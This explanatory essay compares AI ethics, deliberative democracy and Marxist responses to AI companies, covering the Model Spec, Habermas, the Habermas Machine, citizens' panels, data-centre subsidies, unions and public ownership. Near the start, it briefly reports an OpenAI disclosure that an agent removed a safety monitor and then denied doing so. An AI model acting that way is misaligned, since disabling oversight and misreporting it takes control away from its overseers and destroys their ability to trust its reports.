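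The Model Spec also covers only the model and, as OpenAI says, does not describe the whole product. It leaves prices and release dates to the company's managers. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that advertisers would not influence the answers. A model could follow every rule in the Model Spec while OpenAI came to depend on advertisements, and then on the time people spend looking at them.

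The models also do not always follow the rules. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) contains a similar admission about Claude. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the new version of the Model Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

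When an AI company publishes rules for its models, outsiders can hold it to them. Anyone can compare a chatbot's answers with the text, and American consumer law forbids companies from deceiving their customers. If the states suing OpenAI found documents showing that it had knowingly trained its models contrary to its published rules, the Model Spec, they could use the Spec as evidence against it.

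## How does public deliberation compare with the ethical and Marxist answers?

OpenAI alone decides what goes into its Model Spec. Deliberative democrats object to that even when the rules are good. They hold that a decision is legitimate when it rests on public reasoning open to the people it affects, so the call-centre worker whose software reports her pauses should have had a say in the rules that allow it.

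### Habermas on legitimacy

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who died in 2026, did most to develop this view. He started out close to Marxism. Max Horkheimer, a leading figure at the Frankfurt institute where Habermas worked in the 1950s, thought he was a dangerous Marxist and tried to have him dismissed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*.

Habermas held that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it through open discussion, in a lawmaking process that is itself lawful. He accepted that real agreement is messy and often includes compromises. In his account, people who argue in earnest take for granted that anyone able to speak may take part, make or question any claim, and express their needs, without being stopped by force or threats. A manager who is really trying to convince call-centre staff that software timing their pauses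 is fair therefore has to accept that one of them might have a good objection. If she would sack whoever raised it, she is giving an order rather than trying to convince them.

Large societies cannot settle everything by discussion, so they also rely on markets and administration, which Habermas called systems. When chips get more expensive, thousands of companies order fewer of them without anyone having to persuade them. Habermas thought this saved people a great deal of effort. He contrasted systems with the lifeworld, the part of life where people coordinate by understanding one another, as in families, friendships and civil society.

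Habermas used "colonisation of the lifeworld" to describe the harm done when money or administrative power takes over matters that depend on mutual understanding. The sale of Character.AI's platform after the company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 is an example. People had confided in its chatbots much as they would in a friend, and the company said adult users' data would go to the buyer. An ethicist would ask whether the users had consented, and a Marxist would ask who profited. Habermas's theory also covers damage that nobody profits from, such as when a government requires chatbots to uphold its official values.

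The theory explains less about class. Habermas thought the welfare state had largely pacified the conflict between workers and owners. That was a reasonable description of West Germany when he published his main work in 1981, but it doesn't describe the Kenyan data workers, who have little social protection.

Public debate also has to affect what governments do. In Habermas's account, discussion among citizens generates communicative power, which lawmakers turn into the state's administrative power by passing laws. The political theorist William Scheuerman objected that Habermas never explained which institutions would do this, or how. Many supporters of deliberation have since tried to solve this problem with mini-publics, small groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and make recommendations.

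### Did Marx reduce society to labour?

Habermas set out an early disagreement with Marx in *The Idea of the Theory of Knowledge as Social Theory* (1968). On his reading, Marx believed humans made themselves through labour, and so treated even people's reflection on their own society as a kind of production. Habermas separated work, in which people try to control nature and what matters is whether the method succeeds, from interaction between people. Interaction takes place under shared norms, and the important question is whether those norms rest on agreement or on force.

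Progress in work doesn't guarantee progress in interaction. Machines could take over all necessary work while a few people still ruled everyone else. Habermas found one passage in the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857–58, that suggests otherwise. In it, Marx expects machinery to cut necessary labour to a minimum and free everyone's time for art and science. But Habermas pointed out that Marx did not repeat the idea in *Capital* and, elsewhere in the same notebooks, denied that machinery would free workers by itself.

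Habermas conceded that Marx's studies of capitalism dealt with both work and interaction, so his charge is only that Marx's philosophical account of those studies left interaction out. Marx's history of the Ten Hours' Act supports the concession, since it covers inspectors, magistrates and protests as much as machines. The charge is a stronger objection to left accelerationists, who expect automation to bring freedom.

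Marxists reply that wage labour is already a relation between people, because one side owns the workplace and the other has to sell its time. Habermas's scheme also seems to put the workplace beyond discussion, because it treats the economy as a system that runs without norms. The sociologist Hans Joas objected that every sphere of life contains many kinds of action. Google's employees, for example, were arguing about right and wrong when they protested against Project Maven.

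### Buhmann and Fieseler's model

*Towards a deliberative framework for responsible innovation in artificial intelligence* (Buhmann and Fieseler, 2021) treats the opacity of AI as the main obstacle to public debate about it, since it is hard to debate a technology that few people understand. In later work, Buhmann and Fieseler distinguish three causes of this opacity. A company may keep a system secret, only specialists may be able to follow it, or even its developers may be unable to trace how it reached a result. Disclosure helps with secrecy, and explaining the system in plain terms helps when the public lacks expertise. When even the developers can't trace the results, people have to watch what the system does in use.

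Their model divides debate about AI among several forums, because no single one can include everybody and also handle the technical detail. Committees of experts from industry and elsewhere deal with narrow questions, such as how much reliability to give up for lower cost. The wider public judges moral questions and reports harms that appear once people use a system. Mini-publics explain the experts' conclusions to the public and pass the public's concerns back to the experts.

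The model is demanding for industry experts, who have to explain to one another how a system uses its data, and to outsiders why it made a particular decision. They also have to share information that might help competitors. Buhmann and Fieseler adopt a proposal by the political theorist Alfred Moore, in which the experts vote and the losing side then confirms that the majority took its objections seriously. That gives outsiders a reason to trust a discussion they could not follow. Under the model, companies should also stay out of the mini-publics wherever possible.

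For software that screens job applications, the experts could test whether different training data would reduce a bias against women. Rejected applicants could report that the software also marks down people who took time off to care for a relative, which nobody on the committee had thought to check. A mini-public could then press the experts to investigate.

Buhmann and Fieseler admit that companies have reasons to keep their information advantages, and that talking to critics may be easier than changing what they do. They hope that some of today's ethics washing will turn out to be an early stage of real commitment. Anthropic's arrangement with METR's evaluators gives this hope limited support, because the company gave outsiders access but heavily redacted their report. Another weakness is that the mini-publics Buhmann and Fieseler suggest are groups convened by bodies such as the Royal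 Society and a professional association of engineers, whose members are mostly specialists. Under their model, nobody has the power to make a company act on the forums' conclusions, either.

### What have panels and consultations changed?

Companies and governments have consulted the public about AI several times since 2022, usually on a small scale.

| Consultation | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
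| EU citizens' panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | About 140 Europeans chosen by lot | 23 recommendations, which the European Commission cited in its strategy |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 people in England | Seven recommendations, with no duty on the government to respond |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model and one new principle for Claude |
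| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | A report on how participants' opinions changed |
| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Some changes to the text |

Anthropic's consultation is the easiest to follow from start to finish. The company and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked people online what rules an AI model should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The resulting list overlapped by about half with the rules Anthropic had written itself. Researchers trained a model on the public's list and found it less biased than one trained on the company's, and equally good at language and mathematics. Anthropic did not adopt the public's list for the models it sold, but in March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise to its own rules, on respect for disabled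 people.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways of consulting the public. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and found that the projects shared assumptions the teams rarely stated. They suggest that better forms of participation may have to come from outside the technology industry. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised the programme, has said that AI companies' incentives are "completely misaligned with the common good".

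The companies mainly asked how a chatbot should behave, and did not ask the public to decide when to release a model, what to charge for it or who should share the profits. Governments could have asked such questions, but the EU panel's recommendations were very friendly to business. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) describes how the organisers introduced participants to a virtual-reality artist who presented the metaverse as a place where people could be truly equal. The organisers sent everyone goggles for the second session, but held nearly all of it by ordinary video call. The panel went on to recommend close cooperation with the private sector.

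Consultation can change an algorithm when the organisation in charge is willing to act. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered how many years a transplant would add to a patient's life, which critics thought might be unfair to the elderly. After many rounds of public comment from patients, doctors and others, a new algorithm that weighed ten factors replaced it. The process took twenty years, but the organisers had the authority to change the rules, and people who disliked the result could not move the kidneys to another system.

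### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to speed up deliberation by automating the mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system they called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain.

Five people each spend about five minutes writing down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election and shows the group the drafts that do best. The participants rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to write new versions. The process takes about fifteen minutes per question.

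The first experiment compared the machine with human mediators. The researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each to mediate, who was trained and promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges found its statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs and could not revise their statements after criticism, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

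Another experiment measured whether people ended up closer together. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side, so a group that splits three to two scores 20 points and one that splits four to one scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. That is roughly the gain we would see if every group had split three to two and one person joined the larger side in one of every five groups.

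As a control, 75 other groups read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change. But groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the convergence may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

Minority opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the machine's first statement, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and 36 per cent in the revised one. Majorities still grew more often than minorities did.

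Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, which met for three one-hour sessions. Support for easier asylum rose from 39 to 51 per cent and support for a higher minimum wage from 77 to 85 per cent, but opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no experts, and the machine cannot check facts, so a misinformed group could have produced a well-written but mistaken statement.

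The machine's appeal is its scale. The American political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard to combine mass participation, an equal voice for everyone and careful discussion. A referendum lacks careful discussion, and a citizens' assembly lacks mass participation. Tessler and colleagues think a newer model could handle a thousand opinions at once, but they tested groups of only five.

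### Who chooses the question?

Participants in these experiments never spoke to one another. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines citizens in isolated pods talking only to the machine, and thinks it is a mistake to call that deliberation. He fairly criticizes the researchers for not measuring whether people came to respect or trust those they disagreed with. The control groups did not talk either, so the experiments don't show how the machine compares with ordinary conversation.

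Oleart and Palomo Hernández criticise mini-publics as well as the machine. They argue that choosing participants by lot turns politics into a matter for individuals and sidelines trade unions, parties and social movements, which can keep up pressure after a meeting ends. Looking for technical improvements to mini-publics also leaves "unquestioned the political economy of AI", in which a few large companies own most of the technology. They suspect Google of "citizenwashing", or using public participation to cover its pursuit of profit.

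The evidence about Google's motives is weak. The designers have said they do not intend to put the machine into public use, and they published their data. The point about ownership is stronger, but it doesn't follow from how the machine works. One example question in the experiments was whether to privatise Britain's National Health Service, which is a question about ownership. The machine could also help people discuss whether Google should own DeepMind. The important issues are who chooses the questions and whether anyone has to act on the answers.

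Unions and parties also have limits as an alternative. A union at a chip factory may defend its members' pay well but have no reason to consider people who live downstream. Choosing panel members by lot brings in some people who have never joined any organisation. The two approaches could work together if unions and residents' groups helped set a panel's agenda and then campaigned for its conclusions.

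### The threat to invest elsewhere

Even a panel that asked the right questions would face the structural power of capital, because the county or country it advises needs investors for jobs and taxes. The best-known account of this power comes from Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist who was not a Marxist. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he pointed out that a government can forbid companies to do things but, in a market economy, cannot usually order them to invest. It has to give them reasons to invest, so officials listen to business in a way they listen to no other group. In a 1982 essay Lindblom compared the market to a prison because the punishment is automatic. If a law makes investment less profitable, owners invest less and people lose their jobs, without anyone conspiring or making a threat.

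An owner's power to leave is a serious problem for deliberative democrats. A panel could follow all of Habermas's rules for fair argument, with nobody silenced, and its members could still vote for what the owner wants because they have correctly worked out that they would lose jobs if they refused and the owner left.

Something like this happened in France in 2019 and 2020, when 150 citizens chosen by lot spent months working out how to cut the country's carbon emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals without filtering them. He accepted 146 of the 149 in principle, although his government later weakened many of them. One of the three he rejected was a 4 per cent levy on large companies' dividends, which he said would discourage investment.

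Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used a mathematical model in 1988 to examine how tight this constraint is. They found that a government can redistribute a great deal of income without reducing investment if it chooses the right tax. Suppose an investor can earn $10 million a year, or 10 per cent, on a $100 million project. A 25 per cent tax on the profit leaves her $7.5 million, and she may prefer something else that pays 8 per cent. If she can deduct the cost of the project from her other taxable profits, she saves $25 million in tax when she builds. The project then costs her only $75 million, and $7.5 million a year is still a 10 per cent return. Owners pay the tax mainly on profits they take out and spend.

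This result does not hold if investors expect the tax before it takes effect. An investor who expects it to begin next year does better to wait, because a project she builds now gets no deduction and its later profits will be taxed. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that investment falls while people are anticipating the change. This is awkward for deliberative democrats, since long public debates give investors plenty of time to anticipate it. The calculation also leaves out the option of investing elsewhere.

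At least ten American states each give up more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to attract data centres, according to a 2025 report by Good Jobs First, a group that monitors subsidies. They may be giving away more than they need to. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed research on business incentives in 2018 and estimated that incentives change the location decisions of between 2 and 25 per cent of the companies that receive them. Most would have come anyway, but officials offer the money because they cannot tell which companies would come without it.

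### Law and binding votes

Investors can use the threat of moving to win concessions only if the rules are different elsewhere. A company can leave a county that charges too much, but it gains nothing by moving to the next one if a state law covers both. Ohio's minimum power charge for new data centres works this way. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell in Europe wherever they are based, so a company cannot avoid it by moving an office to Texas.

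The same pressure can return at a higher level, because countries also compete for investment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months, after complaints from companies and the American government. Moving a decision to a larger jurisdiction makes leaving more expensive for companies, but they can still threaten to do it.

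Panels also do better when their advice leads to a binding decision. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 ordinary members, recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion. The constitution required a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters supported the change in May 2018. The government could not quietly drop the result, as Macron's government could with inconvenient proposals on climate policy. Ireland is an easy case, though, because no major investor stood to lose money from the vote.

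Deliberative democrats' best reply to Marxists is that public ownership would leave disputes to settle. If the public owned the data centres, people would still disagree about where to build them, how much water they should use and whether hospitals or film studios should have priority. Soviet officials had no shareholders, yet they hid a fault in Chernobyl's type of reactor, and they faced no public argument that could have forced them to reveal it.

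Marx's own writing supports this reply. In a passage of the *Grundrisse* that Habermas discusses, Marx distinguishes workers whom someone else has combined from workers who combine "of their own accord". Marxists need a theory of deliberation as much as deliberative democrats need a theory of ownership, because workers can't combine of their own accord without talking to one another and having some way to settle disagreements.

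### One data centre, three answers

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in a rural county. It would normally pay the county $25 million a year in tax, but it asks for an exemption worth $20 million a year and says it will build in the next county if refused. The data centre would employ 100 people and use local water and power lines. The county board has to vote on the request.

An ethicist would begin with the duties the company and the board owe to residents. She would ask the company to publish an assessment of how the project would affect wells, electricity bills and noise. The publicity might lead the company to promise, as Microsoft did in 2026, to pay the full cost of the power supply. It would be harder to persuade the company to give up the exemption, which is legal and worth $20 million a year to it. A critic such as James Steinhoff would expect the company to keep promises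 that cost less than that and refuse to make any that cost more.

A deliberative democrat would ask who has information about a project. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby, at the University of Mary Washington, found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres had signed non-disclosure agreements with developers. Residents can't debate a project when their officials have promised not to discuss it. A deliberative democrat would have a county choose forty residents by lot, let them question the company and independent engineers, and require its board to respond publicly to their recommendations.

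Open debate could weaken the company's threat to build elsewhere. The engineers might tell the panel that the next county cannot supply enough power for another two years. If the data centre would earn $200 million a year after running costs, the delay could cost the company up to $400 million. An exemption of $20 million a year for fifteen years is worth at most $300 million, so the company is probably bluffing and the board can refuse the exemption.

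A Marxist would point to the case where the next county does have the power. The board can then have $5 million a year or nothing, so it grants the exemption. The next county offers to take $4 million, and the bidding continues until the tax barely covers the cost of roads and water. Both counties would do better if they held out for $25 million, but a county that holds out alone gets nothing, however well its residents deliberate. The Marxist would want a state-wide rule and a campaign to win it, and in the longer term public ownership of the data centre.

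| | Diagnosis | Remedy | Blind spot | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | The company neglects its duties to residents | Impact assessment, disclosure and promises | Duties that cost more than a bad reputation | Companies drop their promises once publicity fades |
| Deliberative democracy | The people affected had no informed say | A panel whose advice the board must answer | The owner's power to leave | Well-informed panels with binding votes keep giving way to investors |
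| Marxism | The owner controls the investment | State-wide rules, organised pressure and public ownership | How people settle disputes once they are the owners | Counties refuse exemptions and usually get the investment anyway |

Tucson, in Arizona, faced a similar decision in August 2025. After crowded public meetings, the city council voted unanimously not to annex the site of a large planned data centre called Project Blue, which would have used the city's water system. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water.

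## What do Marxists propose instead?

Marx declined to write recipes "for the cook-shops of the future" and left his followers to work out the details of public ownership. Their proposals for AI range from clauses in a union contract to a planned economy, and most address only part of the Marxist complaint. For example, rules that make companies more careful may not change who gets the profits, and taxing those profits may not change what companies build.

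### Bargaining over AI

Union bargaining is the most modest proposal, because workers can start without winning an election. They seek a contract that requires their employer to give notice and negotiate before introducing an AI tool. An arbitrator can rule against an employer that breaks the contract.

According to *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, from the American journalists' union NewsGuild, an arbitrator found that Politico had launched two AI products without the notice, bargaining or human oversight its contract required. One summarised live political events and the other wrote reports for subscribers. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that management dismantled the tools. The NewsGuild has 85 to 90 contracts with AI clauses. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, the contract requires AI to support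 workers, not replace them. Hollywood writers won similar protections in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Studios must tell writers when material is AI-generated and cannot make them use AI.

These agreements make employers take account of workers even when that costs money, but they cover few people. Unions represent 11.2 per cent of American workers, 4.4 per cent of those in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent of those in finance. A contract also protects people who already have jobs, whereas AI has so far affected employment mainly by reducing the hiring of young people. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studied three agreements, concluded from an Italian case that a union may be unable to stop an AI tool but can help govern its use.

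Workers have occasionally tried to bargain over what their company makes. In 1976, shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer that was cutting jobs, proposed about 150 products their members could make instead of military equipment, including heat pumps and kidney machines. Management refused to negotiate over the plan because the choice of products belonged to the owners.

Workers who own their firm can make that choice themselves, but Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German Marxist, argued around 1900 that a cooperative must drive its members as hard as a capitalist would or its competitors will ruin it. A law firm owned by its lawyers would still have to cut the time it spends on a brief from ten hours to five once its rivals had done so, but it could share out the remaining hours instead of dismissing the juniors.

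### Sanctions, data cooperatives and planning

In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson and colleagues call on governments to confront AI companies directly, with policy that is sceptical of capital and even antagonistic to it. They think large firms treat fines as a minor cost, so they propose other sanctions, such as suspending a system, ordering its redesign or excluding the company from public contracts.

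Suppose a feature that breaks the rules earns $200 million a year and the fine is $50 million. The company can pay the fine and keep the feature. If the regulator instead switches the feature off until the company fixes it, each month of delay costs the company about $17 million. Italy's data protection authority did something similar in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form for people to object to the use of their data in training.

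Ericson and colleagues also recommend data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and decide together who may use it. Their examples of community control include Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of recorded Māori speech in ten days, built its own speech recognition system and kept control of the recordings. Te Hiku had bargaining power because few such recordings existed. A cooperative of English-speaking internet users would have much less, since a developer could easily do without their posts.

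The planning they propose is more limited than a planned economy. Governments would decide in advance where AI is suitable, rather than react once companies have sold it. For example, if a state uses AI to make up for a shortage of nurses and doctors, only patients who can afford a second opinion can protect themselves from the AI's mistakes, and a planner would consider that before buying it.

Liberals could accept most of this, and Ericson and colleagues cite Adam Smith and John Maynard Keynes in support. A harder problem is that Ericson and colleagues think companies have captured AI policy, yet want to give the state more power over AI. One such power is exclusion from public contracts, which Pete Hegseth used to punish Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use. They also recommend restricting lobbying and officials' moves into industry, which would reduce capture but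 not the structural power of capital.

### Public chips and public models

Public ownership is one response to the claim that profit decides which AI gets built. Cecilia Rikap, Cédric Durand and three co-authors proposed in *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024) that states jointly build computing infrastructure outside the control of the largest companies. Eurozine's *Digital socialism* urges social democrats to leave "the comfort zone of regulation" and campaign for different technological infrastructures.

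Several governments have tried this on a small scale. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus in September 2025. They also published their training methods, trained the model on text in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites that had asked not to be copied. Its developers compared it with models Meta had released the year before. In the United States, a pilot of the National AI Research Resource had given more than 400 research teams access to computing and other tools by 2025, although companies including Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of these resources.

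Money is the main obstacle to public AI laboratories. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend that much about every four hours in 2026. A public laboratory can be useful without matching that spending, because users such as housing charities don't need the most advanced model. Ericson and colleagues compare such laboratories to public broadcasters, which can make programmes that advertisers would not pay for.

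### Refusal

Some Marxists want to stop AI rather than bring it under collective ownership. They take inspiration from the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery from 1811 because employers were using it to cut pay and replace skilled labour. In *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), the Marxist media scholar Gavin Mueller argues that resisting technology helps workers organise, because it shows them whom they have to fight.

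Marx was less sympathetic to machine-breaking. He wrote that workers needed time to learn to distinguish machinery from the way capital used it. But machine-breaking sometimes worked. The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm thought the most effective campaign was in 1830, when English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, because farmers did not bring the machines back on the old scale.

Refusal could protect the public where persuasion has failed, but others can take over the rejected work. Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after employees protested, and Palantir went on to supply the system that helped choose targets in Iran. An industry-wide refusal would work better, but it would also deny people uses of AI they want, such as free legal advice or better cancer screening.

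### Taking over automation

Left accelerationists want more automation and less work. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams made the best-known case for this in *Inventing the Future* (2015), which demands full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income paid regularly to everyone, whether or not they have a job. Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) is even more optimistic.

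Suppose AI halves the labour in everything people buy, as it did for legal briefs, and prices fall by half. A lawyer who earns $25 an hour could then buy the same goods by working twenty hours a week instead of forty, because $500 would buy what $1,000 used to. But her firm also makes $25 from each hour she works, so it would rather she worked forty. Accelerationists therefore need a law limiting working hours, and a basic income that lets people turn down bad jobs.

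Shorter hours are practical in at least some workplaces. In a British trial in 2022, 61 organisations with about 2,900 workers cut hours without cutting pay, and 56 of them were still doing so when the trial ended. The organisations had volunteered, so firms that expected trouble probably stayed out.

The political difficulty is that workers won shorter hours in the past partly because employers needed them, and full automation would remove that advantage just when everyone depended on a basic income. Khreiche reports that *Inhuman Power* considers a basic income combined with environmental planning insufficient, and finds more promise in ecosocialist and "degrowth" movements, which want rich countries to produce less. Ten years after *Inventing the Future*, Kayser-Bril's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* accepts that machines could make work less tedious if people shared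 the benefits fairly, but argues that generative AI "does not quite work that way".

### Can socialists use capitalist AI?

Luddites and accelerationists disagree partly about whether a machine can serve a different purpose once its owners change. Lenin thought it could. He had condemned Frederick Taylor's management methods as exploitation, but in 1918 he told Soviet managers to adopt them. Akrawi (2025) argues in *The Capitalist Vision of Artificial Intelligence* that AI "reflects the class structure of the system that produced it". An essay in the magazine Logic goes further, connecting inequality to AI's basic operation, which divides messy situations into categories. On that view, a system that sorts welfare claimants would still sort them under public ownership.

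VFRAME uses the same kind of image recognition as military drones to document war crimes. Adam Harvey, an artist and software developer, and his collaborators built it to help human rights researchers search thousands of hours of video from Syria for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* describes how they had few pictures of the weapons, so they made three-dimensional models and generated thousands of realistic images for training. Friends and colleagues labelled the real footage themselves.

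Evgeny Morozov, who rejected the idea of techno-feudalism, agrees that technology can take other forms but thinks socialists have to invent them. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he argues that closed, general-purpose models in distant data centres reflect capitalist choices about scale, ownership and users' dependence, and that even the friendly chat window was a product decision. He wants cities, cooperatives and social movements to try out alternatives, such as a model that residents govern and use in schools and clinics.

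Some parts of an AI system seem easier to repurpose than others. Chips and training methods are the easiest. Software that counts a content moderator's idle minutes has little use in a workplace where nobody disciplines her for them.

Ownership isn't the only problem that needs fixing. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) classes flattery and overconfident answers as technological problems, and theft of publishers' content and unfair energy costs as capitalist ones. These categories overlap, because OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT after users in a trial liked it. But a public laboratory without shareholders could also end up with a flattering model if it trained the model on users' ratings.

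### The calculation debate

A socialist economy would also have to decide who gets the chips. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not allocate resources rationally. If the public owns all the machines, he reasoned, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices, and planners can't tell which method of production is cheapest.

Suppose a hospital can read its scans with either 20 chips and 4 radiologists or 5 chips and 10 radiologists. If a radiologist costs $100,000 a year and a chip $10,000, the first method costs $600,000 and the second $1.05 million. If a chip costs $50,000, the first costs $1.4 million and the second $1.25 million. The first method is cheaper as long as a chip costs less than $40,000. Without a price, the planner doesn't know how badly others need the 15 extra chips.

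The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves and adjust them. If requests for chips exceeded the supply, planners would raise the price until enough hospitals switched to another method. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich later showed how to calculate such valuations from the quantities available, and computers have since made far larger calculations possible.

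Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, made a stronger objection in 1945. He argued that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes constantly. A technician may know that one clinic's old scanner confuses the software, but nobody would think to put that on a planner's form. In a market she doesn't have to report it, because the clinic buys fewer chips and the price reflects its decision.

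In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that giant companies already plan on the scale of a national economy. Walmart's departments don't trade with each other, and the company shares sales data with suppliers so that they can plan deliveries. The book contrasts Walmart with Sears, an American retailer whose chief executive made its divisions compete like separate firms. Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018, although it had other problems too.

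Walmart still buys goods at market prices and loses customers if it plans badly, whereas a state monopoly has neither guide. AI could help with Hayek's problem, since a language model can read repair notes and emails containing information that official forms leave out. It would help less with incentives. Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity because a good year led to a higher target the next year, and a model trained on their reports would have learned the false figures. Planners could monitor the factories directly, but that would bring back the surveillance that content moderators in Nairobi complain about. China's planners avoid some of these problems by leaving most production to companies that compete for profit.

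AI companies also plan internally, since managers divide up the chips. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team that reportedly never received it. Evidently, it was harder to ensure that someone could enforce a sensible allocation than to work one out.

Aaron Benanav, who attributes the shortage of good jobs to slow growth, has designed an economy meant to avoid both markets for capital and a single central plan. People would spend credits that they couldn't trade, while firms would invest using separate points. Elected or otherwise accountable boards would award points according to several goals, such as free time, care and sustainability. An open statistical system would show, for instance, how many homes a country could build if it also cut carbon emissions and shortened the working week.

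Firms in this system would compete on the chosen measures, so they would have reason to manipulate them. Morozov objects that people cannot settle their goals first and then apply them to AI, because using AI changes what they want. Benanav complained that this misrepresented him, and Morozov replied in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* that he had explicitly credited Benanav with allowing values to change. Morozov is right that nobody voted on how chatbots should fit into friendship or teaching. But his many local experiments would all need chips, and some body like Benanav's boards would have to share them out.

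### Bans, taxes and public funds

Some American politicians propose remedies that overlap with the Marxist ones. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, a senator who calls himself a democratic socialist, and the Texas congressman Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. It has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

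The bill addresses the claim that firms put profit before safety, and it would bind all American developers at once, as the factory laws bound the mill owners. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that it also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. Casar has since suggested a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. A Marxist would add that the same owners could resume work under the new agency's rules, and would still decide what to build and keep the profits.

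Taxes on capital, such as the progressive one that Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel propose, spread the gains from AI but leave decisions about it with the owners.

Sanders's other bill, introduced in June, aims at both. The government would take half the shares of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put them in a public fund. According to his Senate office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), paying out 5 per cent a year would give every American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block harmful decisions. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it (Fortune, 2026).

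The payment would be hard to sustain. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and private shareholders would own the other half, so the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends. Some of them are still losing money. The fund could sell shares instead, but then the public would gradually lose control. The $7 trillion is also fictitious capital, and if it halved, so would the payments.

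OpenAI has also suggested a "public wealth fund" (Roll Call, 2026), but Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" as well. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake (Abdullahi, 2026). If the government held 5 per cent of all the companies in Sanders's plan, the same payout would come to about $100 a person and the government would have little say.

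Sweden came closer to a Marxist version. In 1976 Rudolf Meidner, an economist for the trade union confederation, proposed that companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits to union-run funds each year. If a company earned 10 per cent on its capital, the funds would receive shares worth 2 per cent of the company each year and own half of it after about 35 years. Business owners marched against the plan in Stockholm. A Social Democratic government introduced a much weaker version in 1984, and a centre-right government abolished it in the early 1990s.

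A public fund can also give voters a reason to put profit first. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil money abroad, has ethical rules that can require it to sell a company's shares. In November 2025 parliament suspended such sales while it reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.
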